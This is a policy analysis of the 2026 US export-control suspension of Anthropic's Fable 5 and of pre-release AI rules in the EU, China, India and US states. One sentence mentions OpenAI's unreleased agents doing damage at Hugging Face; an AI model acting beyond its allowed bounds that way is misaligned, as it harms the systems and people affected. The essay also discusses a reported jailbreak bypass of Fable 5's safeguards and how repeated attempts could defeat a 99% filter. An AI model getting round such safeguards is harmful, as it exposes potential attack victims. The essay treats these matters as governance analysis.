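In the spring, Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview, the flaw-finding model it was withholding from the public, but the White House refused. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, later observed that the United States had no clear, public process for restricting a privately developed model. Anthropic therefore had no published criteria it could meet to change the decision. Wider access would have given outsiders more accounts to break into, but it would also have let more defenders search their own software for flaws.

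Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and the dispute had gone to court. The Commerce Department, meanwhile, had an agreement with Anthropic to test the company's models before release.

### A review that companies may decline

Trump had planned to sign a broader executive order on 21 May, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft would have given the government 90 days to examine a new model, according to Tom's Hardware. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, cut this to 30 days.

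*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask officials whether a model it is still building qualifies, and can then give the officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then spent 60 days strengthening their systems before public release, the public would wait 90 days.

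The order also creates a clearinghouse to check reported software flaws, decide which to fix first and distribute patches. This could help maintainers like those who fell behind on the flaws Mythos found. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury, which leads the work, had not specifically requested money for it. The analysis also warns that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if officials define a covered model too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

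Under section 3(c), officials cannot use section 3 to require a licence or advance approval for releasing a model. But the order doesn't repeal any other law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, which allowed the Commerce Department to demand a licence under export law ten days later.

### Why an order about foreigners shut off everyone

On 12 June, shortly after launching Fable 5 and a less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to get a licence from his department before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The rule also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

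Under US export controls, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. A Canadian living in Texas therefore needed the same permission as a user in Toronto. Anthropic would have had to know each user's citizenship, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company closed both models to everyone because it could not reliably establish users' citizenship immediately.

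A check that correctly identified 99% of foreign users would still have admitted 10,000 of every million, and Anthropic could have faced a criminal penalty for admitting them. Closing the models to everyone was the safe way to comply, although the letter did not forbid Americans to use them.

### What the government knew, and what Anthropic disputed

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and later reports attributed the discovery to researchers at Amazon. Officials feared that people could use the model for cyberattacks if its safeguards failed, but did not publicly disclose a specific threat. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the administration had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate and used export controls only as "a last resort".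 These remarks do not establish what officials had asked for or whether Anthropic had refused.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the demonstration it had reviewed found a small number of minor, already known flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work and that defenders used such abilities every day. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

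If the security experts were right about other public models, shutting down Fable 5 took little from an attacker, who could switch to one of them. The claim is fairly strong, because the experts can test what those models do. But a demonstration that finds minor flaws shows only the minimum that someone could do with a bypass. Only safeguards separated Fable 5's users from the abilities of Mythos 5, so officials could reasonably ask what a more determined attacker could do. The experts also couldn't assess any evidence that the government was keeping secret.

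Anthropic responded to the worry about worse attacks by pointing to the testing done before the launch. The company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic said the reported bypass was narrow. It argued that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling a model over a narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

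That is a good argument against recalling every model that somebody jailbreaks. It is weaker against a stricter standard for the few models whose safeguards block the most dangerous abilities, because the same kind of failure can expose more in those models. To apply such a standard fairly, the government would have to specify which abilities matter and how serious a bypass has to be, and Lutnick's letter specified neither.

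### Stretching export law

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office in his department, sends to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

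Both grounds required new readings of the law. The January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce, covered model weights, but Lutnick seemed to treat the model itself as controlled technology. Export law defines technology as information that people need to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not say what that item was.

He also treated use of a hosted model as an export, although Fable 5's users never received its weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of software was not an export if the customer did not receive the underlying technology or source code. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators doubted BIS already had that power.

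The geographical reach was also new. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis to worry about foreign military intelligence. But the firm found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person because of a concern about certain countries' spies. Under this requirement, even a hospital in a friendly country had to stop using Fable 5.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its legal authority. Because the department lifted the controls before the end of the month, judges may never have to decide whether it had interpreted the law correctly.

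In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for ordinary export licences. Kessler would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, but did not say what it had found.

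### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he had decided suitable safeguards were in place for them. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it could restore the model to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. For a few days, the approved organisations had the less restricted model while the public still could not use Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. This was consistent with the department's concern, since vetted defenders posed less risk than anonymous users.

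Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. Another letter to the company set out the terms. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it released current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. The Atlantic Council adds that Mythos 5 would remain available only to approved US organisations. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

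During the shutdown, Anthropic also worked with the government to train a new filter that blocked the reported bypass more than 99% of the time, according to the Free Press Journal. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the filter missed 1% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Repeated attempts would also give Anthropic more chances to notice and close the account, so the filter is most useful when combined with monitoring.

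### The limited rollout of GPT-5.6

The government got a similar result from OpenAI without an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it had shown the government what its new models could do and would release them first to a small group. It had told officials who was taking part. In the statement, which Mayer Brown quotes without naming OpenAI, the company called this a "short-term step" and expected broader access within weeks. It wanted a repeatable process for later models, and had complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable.

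Officials had a better opportunity to act with GPT-5.6 than with Fable 5 because the public did not yet depend on it. A staged launch delays new customers but doesn't interrupt people's work as a recall does. But OpenAI also agreed to the request two weeks after the government had forced its rival's best models offline, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision.

### The framework few people have read

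By late July the review framework was nearly ready, but Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported that basic questions were still open, including how the review would work, which models it would cover, and whether it was really voluntary. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that on 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would discuss it at a meeting the next day, but did not describe its contents. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, adds that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

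The framework's text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then, a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the government to publish it. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours large companies, because they had read the framework while officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that knows the threshold can plan its tests and launch dates around it. The framework reportedly exempts some open models, but developers who haven't seen the text can't check whether their models qualify.

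Officials have good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret. Published tests could give attackers useful information, and developers could train their models to appear safe on them. Neither reason applies to the deadlines, the procedure for challenging a decision or a general description of the abilities that trigger a review.

### From the September accord to December

On 29 September executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Trump had begun calling AI. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* describes a voluntary agreement on outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks of what models can do and how they behave. Cyberattacks were among the main risks it covered. The accord seems to have no legal force, and Trump presented it as industry self-regulation.

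On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton said it had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the government, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). The report would be due at the start of February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement. The administration did not state a role for the task force in enforcing the accord.

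On 3 December, members of the task force met the signatories to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These controls include monitoring models to keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Auditors could find problems that a company had missed or ignored, but the published commitments don't give the government a way to stop a release.

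The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December raised a different problem, because the government was concerned about the spread of knowledge. In statements that day, neither the companies nor Clayton mentioned an order to keep the methods secret. An order against publishing mathematics would have faced much stronger free-speech objections than the one on Fable 5. Clayton instead praised cooperation and reminded the companies of their commitments in the accord. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes another official who said the worst outcomes were less likely as long as companies and the government worked together.

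Congress might replace some of these informal arrangements. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand the reporting of safety incidents. This was still a proposal at the start of December.

### The case for acting without a public process

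Speed is the best argument for the Fable 5 order. The Commerce Department stopped access on the evening it sent the letter, while Congress can take months or years to pass a law. Fable 5 was a hosted service, so Anthropic could switch it off quickly and restore it when the department reversed its decision. The order would have been much less effective if Anthropic had published the weights.

Officials also wanted to give defenders time, which maintainers needed, but the shutdown lasted only nineteen days. On the rough estimate from Anthropic's records, maintainers fix unpatched flaws at a rate of about 0.4 a year, so they would repair about 2% of the outstanding flaws in that time. The shutdown was better suited to repairing one model's safeguards than to getting software patched widely. A review that gave defenders several months before a launch could help them more than a sudden recall.

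The lack of a statute partly excuses the use of export law. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Congress had not created such a process, so officials who believed the danger was urgent had to persuade the company or use a law poorly suited to the purpose. This is a better excuse for improvising once than for doing so repeatedly, especially after officials had time to write clear rules.

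### The case against secret and informal control

Nationality was a poor test of who was dangerous. The order's terms allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5 but barred a Canadian hospital's security team. In practice, the order stopped the criminal too, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. The order made more sense as a defence against foreign spies, but officials did not say publicly that any spy had tried to use the model.

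The secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. Officials decided which organisations could use Mythos 5, and under the executive order they help select who gets early access to other models. A security company with early access can find flaws for its customers before its competitors can. Critics have another reason to suspect unequal treatment because the government had an earlier dispute with Anthropic, and it sent Anthropic an order but OpenAI a request. However, officials restricted both companies' models within two weeks, which is some evidence that they weren't simply trying to punish Anthropic. Without written criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials treated the companies differently because their models posed different risks.

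Informal pressure can also make a voluntary review compulsory in practice. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process. Suppose a month of review would cost a company $300 million in delayed sales and a sudden shutdown $1 billion. If refusing the review raised the chance of a shutdown by more than 30 percentage points, the company would expect to save money by agreeing. The government would then have most of the power of a licensing system without having to publish its rules or defend a refusal in court.

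Cooperation did not reliably protect a company either. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and still received the order. Other developers may conclude that they should share more with officials to avoid surprises, or that sharing gains them little. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Some Republicans were uneasy too, and Keith Self of Texas asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

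### Did the restrictions prevent an attack?

Nobody can know from the public record whether the government prevented an attack. If public access to Fable 5 would have led to an average of one serious attack a year, the chance of no serious attack in any nineteen-day period would still have been about 95%. The lack of one in June is therefore almost no evidence of whether the order worked. An attacker who lost access could also have used another model or waited until July.

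Anthropic could have searched for earlier uses of the reported bypass, because it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. In its statement on 12 June, the company said it had received no report of a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result. This is weak evidence that nobody had caused serious harm by then, since victims might not yet have noticed an attack or traced it to the model. The government may hold secret intelligence about people who planned to use Fable 5, but that would not prove they would have succeeded.

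## What rules apply before release in other countries and in US states?

American officials used export law in a new way to shut off Claude Fable 5. Lawmakers in Europe, China and some US states have instead written rules that developers can read before a launch. Nearly all of these rules apply when a company offers a model to other people, so they do little about a company that only demonstrates what its model can do. Most also let the company decide whether to release the model, though officials may be able to intervene afterwards.

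### What counts as entering the EU market

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI models much like other products. A company takes on duties when it places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not it charges. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples, including a chatbot on a website, access through an API, a file for public download, and a copy on a customer's own servers, so both hosted access and published weights count. Developers based outside the EU, such as in California or Hangzhou, have the same duties if they supply a model in the EU.

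The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, whose effects could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above that threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical incidents, and loss of control among the dangers developers must consider.

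The European Commission acknowledges that computing power is a rough guide to danger. A small model could be unusually good at finding software flaws and still fall below the threshold. The Commission can add such a model to the group, but it has to learn about the model first. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it isn't among the most advanced. The developer can't use its safeguards as grounds for removing the model from the group, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing the risk. This is especially sensible for open models, since users can remove the safeguards.

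Developers also have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. They plan their computing in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. If the company behind Sieve, the imaginary flaw-finding model, decided on 1 March to use 3 × 10^25 operations to train it, it would have to notify the Commission by 15 March, even if it didn't intend to launch Sieve until September. But the notice mainly covers how much computing the company expects to use and how it made the estimate, so officials would know that a large model was coming but might learn nothing about its ability to break into computers.

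### Does a demonstration count?

A controlled demonstration probably doesn't count as placing a model on the market. The European Commission refers developers to the EU's general guidance on product rules for the meaning of that term. Under that guidance, a company can show or operate a product at a trade fair or demonstration without placing it on the market, as long as it controls the product, for example by using expert operators and limiting public contact. A visible sign must also warn that the company can't sell the product until the product complies with the law.

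Britain kept an EU rule on protective equipment, *Making available, putting into service and exhibition at trade fairs, etc*. It lets a manufacturer show, for example, a safety helmet that doesn't meet the requirements, if a sign makes this clear and the manufacturer protects the people at the demonstration.

If the company's own engineers ran Sieve against a test machine on stage, they would fit this description fairly well. The company would have less control and a weaker argument if visitors could type in their own requests. The product guidance predates the AI Act and mostly concerns physical goods, so the Commission still has to judge each case separately.

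Another problem is that the conditions only protect people at the trade fair, where a faulty helmet can hurt whoever is wearing it. A sign next to the stage wouldn't protect a hospital in another country if a video of Sieve helped someone attack it months later.

Under the product guidance, an advertising campaign or an invitation to buy counts as making a product available if the product is finished and the offer could lead to a sale. The company could probably announce, without taking on any duties, that Sieve finds flaws better than most professionals. If it added a form for European customers to order access, it might have to comply with the Act, even though an attacker would learn nothing new from the form.

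Trusted access is more likely to count than a demonstration. The Commission's examples set no minimum number of customers, so supplying Sieve to forty European security firms would probably be enough. The company would have a better case for an exception if it gave the firms an unfinished version only for testing.

In its first year of supervising models such as Claude Mythos Preview, the European Commission depended on developers to give it access. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access. OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The duties on developers had applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026.

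### Research and models that stay inside the company

The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. This exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the copy of the *EU AI Act* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. A separate exclusion covers models built and used only for scientific research. A university could therefore train Sieve, publish its method and keep the model to itself without taking on a provider's duties.

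The exclusion is harder to reconcile with other parts of the European Commission's guidelines, under which a model's life cycle starts at its first large training run and developers should manage systemic risk from then on. The most likely reading is that a company planning to sell a model has to prepare during training, while a company that never supplies its model doesn't become a provider. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

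The Commission also counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for other people, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. For example, a company that relied on Sieve to secure a browser it offers to Europeans might have to comply, while one that only studied it in a laboratory probably wouldn't. The difference matters because an unreleased model can also do damage, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

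### What open-weight developers still have to do

The Act's open-source exemption mostly removes paperwork. Developers of ordinary open models don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and foreign developers don't have to appoint a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source developers of such models must notify the Commission and keep the models safe and secure.

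To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let people use, change and redistribute the model freely. Licences that allow only research, or that require companies with many users to get a separate licence, don't qualify. But the European Commission allows a developer to check users' identities and forbid seriously dangerous uses, as long as the conditions are proportionate and don't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. The American order on Fable 5 relied on a distinction by country of origin.

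Someone who alters an open model usually takes on no duties as a provider. Under the guidelines, those duties normally apply only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If Sieve took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the alteration would have to use more than 10^25. A person who stripped out its refusals and uploaded the result would be far below that limit. Criminal law might still apply to that person, but under the AI Act the main protection is the original developer's assessment, so it needs to cover an altered copy, like the one OpenAI made of gpt-oss.

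### What the Commission can do now

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a system in which the Commission and the member states share enforcement. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models itself and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

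Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk before any attack occurs if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. If, during talks, the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding.

Developers can launch a model without the Commission's approval, so these powers are much more useful for hosted models than for open ones, whose weights nobody can recall. For open models, the early notice is probably more valuable than the power of recall, if officials use the months before launch to ask what the model can do.

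The Commission began using its powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. One set went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after launch. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. These requests are a preliminary step and don't mean that a company has broken the law.

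The Commission is also building secure facilities where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It would then rely less on developers' accounts. But companies have until August 2027 to make models launched before August 2025 comply, so some older models may not yet meet the rules.

### Assessment before launch in China, and India's brief attempt

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to companies that offer generated text, pictures or other content to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing about its algorithm. Companies have generally waited for regulators to accept the filing before opening a chatbot to everyone, so the filing is similar to a licence.

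Article 2 excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. The measures would therefore not cover a private demonstration of Sieve or its use inside a laboratory. Article 17's test of influence on public opinion is also a poor match for dangerous capabilities, because it can cover a popular chatbot that is no use to a hacker and might miss a specialised hacking tool with few customers.

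The measures don't fit open weights well either. A company that downloads a model and builds a public chatbot with it is offering a service, but a developer that posts the model file on a foreign site has a better argument that it isn't. More recent, nonbinding guidance addresses open models directly. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, a national standards body, recommends that open-source developers and communities work together on rules for disclosing risks, prohibited uses and security obligations. They note that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights are the company's own policy.

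India's written policy briefly went further. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups objected, and the minister responsible said the advisory was aimed at large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models instead.

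The first advisory set no test for companies to pass and no deadline for the ministry to answer. A cautious company might have waited indefinitely, while a bold one could have decided that its model was reliable enough not to need permission. Unreliability was also a poor test for danger, because a model that reliably writes working attacks is more dangerous than one that usually fails. The advisory is weak evidence against requiring permission in general, since the ministry abandoned the rule before anyone could see how a properly designed version would work.

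### Banning tools made for abuse

A ban is easier to design when a tool has hardly any legitimate use. On 2 December 2026, the EU banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that nobody may place such a system on the EU market, put it into service or use it there. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

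Authorities can therefore act against a "nudification" app before anyone has used it, without having to identify a future victim. On the first day of the ban, the Commission also used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps. This could matter as much as the fines, because many users find apps through a few large stores and search engines.

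British ministers included a narrower but stricter offence in the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. It carries a maximum sentence of five years and covers anyone who possesses, makes, adapts or supplies a tool made or adapted to create sexual abuse images of children. The tool can be a program or an electronic file, so a person could commit the offence by keeping model weights tuned for this purpose on a laptop, even without sharing them or making an image.

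The words "made or adapted" limit the offence. A general image model isn't illegal just because somebody could misuse it, but a copy tuned for abuse can be. This fits the way people already share tuned models, but a general model that can make such images without tuning could escape the ban. In the EU, the treatment of such borderline cases may depend on the Commission's draft guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

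To find out whether its model can produce child abuse images, a developer may have to try generating them, and the result could be a crime even if nobody else sees it. The AI Act doesn't cover testing before release, but this exclusion doesn't permit anything that national criminal law prohibits. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting ministers authorise AI companies and child-protection groups to carry out these tests. That is better than a general exception for research, which offenders would try to claim.

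These bans would be a bad model for a law on Sieve. A company defending its network and a criminal attacking it could want the same flaw-finding tool, so a ban on possessing it would hurt both.

### How American states moved from a bar to disclosure

California came close to barring dangerous releases in 2024. A bill called SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from making a covered model available for commercial or public use if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Such harms included a biological weapon that caused mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations in training. Developers could still have tested models that were too dangerous to release.

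The bill didn't set a numerical threshold for unreasonable risk. A one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people gives an expected toll of ten deaths. One court might find that risk unreasonable because the developer could have reduced it cheaply, while another might accept it because the model had large benefits. A flexible standard can cover new dangers, but a developer might not know whether it had complied until the state sued.

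Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it singled out models for their size and cost and could miss smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous. His objection was reasonable, but it supported changing which models the bill covered more than dropping the bar on release.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to notify an authority if someone could die imminently.

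SB 53 doesn't forbid a dangerous release. If a company's plan allowed it, the company could publish a report describing a serious risk and release the model the same day. But a company whose plan promised to withhold models above a certain level of danger would break the law by releasing one, which gives companies a reason to promise less. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

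In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 combines disclosure with audits. An auditor can catch a company that ignores its own safety plan, which the public can't easily do by reading the plan. But a company could follow a weak plan and still release a dangerous model.

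| Rule | Demonstration | Hosted access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | Probably not covered if the developer keeps control and makes no sales offer | Covered, probably even for a few vetted customers | Covered, with no open-source exemption |
| China's 2023 measures | Not covered unless the public can use the service | Covered if open to the mainland public | Covered when someone uses them to run a public service; publishing the file is less clear |
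| India's first advisory (replaced after two weeks) | Not covered | Permission needed for unreliable models | Unclear |
| EU ban on abusive image tools | Covered if someone uses the tool in the EU | Banned | Banned if supplied as part of such a tool |
| UK offence on tools for child abuse images | Possessing the tool is enough | Banned | Banned, even if the owner never shares them |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not covered | Barred if the risk was unreasonable | Barred if the risk was unreasonable |
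| California's SB 53 | Only false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Disclosure, without approval | Disclosure, without approval |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No bar | Disclosure, without approval | Disclosure, without approval |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No bar | Disclosure and audits | Disclosure and audits |

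## How much evidence should a government need to act before misuse?

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have barred releases that carried an "unreasonable risk" of disaster, and the EU can ask a developer to withdraw a model over a "serious and substantiated concern". Both standards allow action before anyone has misused a model, but neither specifies how likely the harm must be. A government doesn't have to wait for an attack, but how much evidence it should need depends on how serious a restriction's drawbacks would be, how much harm it would prevent, and whether officials could still act later.

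### Why the law sometimes acts before harm

Governments often regulate only after a disaster. An Economist leader, republished by Mint, cites the Federal Reserve, which the United States founded after the financial panic of 1907. Mark and Scher add the Federal Aviation Administration, which followed a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Without safety rules, the main protection is liability. Victims can sue whoever harmed them, and the prospect of paying damages encourages companies to be careful.

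In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the people responsible could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

AI developers may be unable to pay for all the damage their models cause, which is a serious problem because it weakens their incentive to prevent it. Suppose that Sieve, the imaginary flaw-finding model, has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and that its developer could pay at most $5 billion. Society's expected loss is $2 billion, but the developer's is at most $100 million. A $500 million safeguard that removed the risk would save society four times what it cost, yet the developer would lose money by buying it. If victims had only a one-in-ten chance of tracing the attack to Sieve,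 the developer's expected loss would fall to at most $10 million.

The other two considerations partly favor liability. A developer usually knows its model better than officials do, although an intelligence agency may know more about the attackers. Reviewing every release costs money even when the models are harmless, while courts hear only cases in which somebody claims to have been hurt.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that it is generally best to use both liability and regulation, because regulators misjudge risks and companies that face only lawsuits discount any harm they won't have to pay for. For AI, this suggests that passing a government review shouldn't protect a developer from being sued. A developer that knew of a danger the officials had missed would still have a reason to fix it.

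### Preventive offences and orders

Criminal law also applies before harm occurs. In Britain, a person who buys a map while intending to commit a terrorist attack can be guilty of preparing for terrorism, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Because the offence depends on intent, a similar law could apply to someone who downloads Sieve to attack a hospital, but not to a developer that publishes it without meaning any harm.

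Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, two Oxford law professors, examined preventive offences in their 2014 book *Preventive Justice*. As Carvalho (2015) explains in *Review of Preventive Justice*, they argue that a state has duties to protect people from harm and to respect individuals' rights, and that protection usually takes priority when the two conflict. They describe eight ways in which preventive offences depart from the orthodox idea of a crime as culpably causing harm.

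Ashworth and Zedner are also concerned about preventive orders that courts impose outside the criminal process. In *Interview with Professors Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner*, Ashworth said that English law had about 25 kinds of these orders, most of which did not require a criminal court. For example, a court that thinks a man may be a danger to children can order him to keep away from playgrounds. Breaking a condition without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Zedner objects that he can face a criminal penalty even though the court made the original order without the protections of a criminal trial.

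The Fable 5 order worked similarly, since Anthropic faced criminal penalties for breaking conditions that were based on a predicted danger. A company that has to close a product doesn't need all the protections of a person facing prison, so proof beyond reasonable doubt would be too high a standard. But the order also cut off customers nobody suspected of anything, which is a good reason to require a written explanation and a chance to appeal.

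Carvalho argues that Ashworth and Zedner rely too heavily on the principles of punishment and pay too little attention to why prevention seems legitimate in a liberal state, sometimes for the sake of liberty itself. This is a fair point about AI, because a patient whose hospital has to close after a cyberattack also loses some freedom. Concern for liberty therefore doesn't always favour leaving developers alone.

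### A threshold for intervention

A government can compare the cost of withholding a model with the harm it expects to prevent. Let C be what society loses if the government withholds the model, H the harm that release might lead to, and a the share of that harm that withholding would avert. If the harm has a probability p, the expected benefit of withholding is p × a × H. The government should intervene when this is greater than C, or when

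p > C/(aH)

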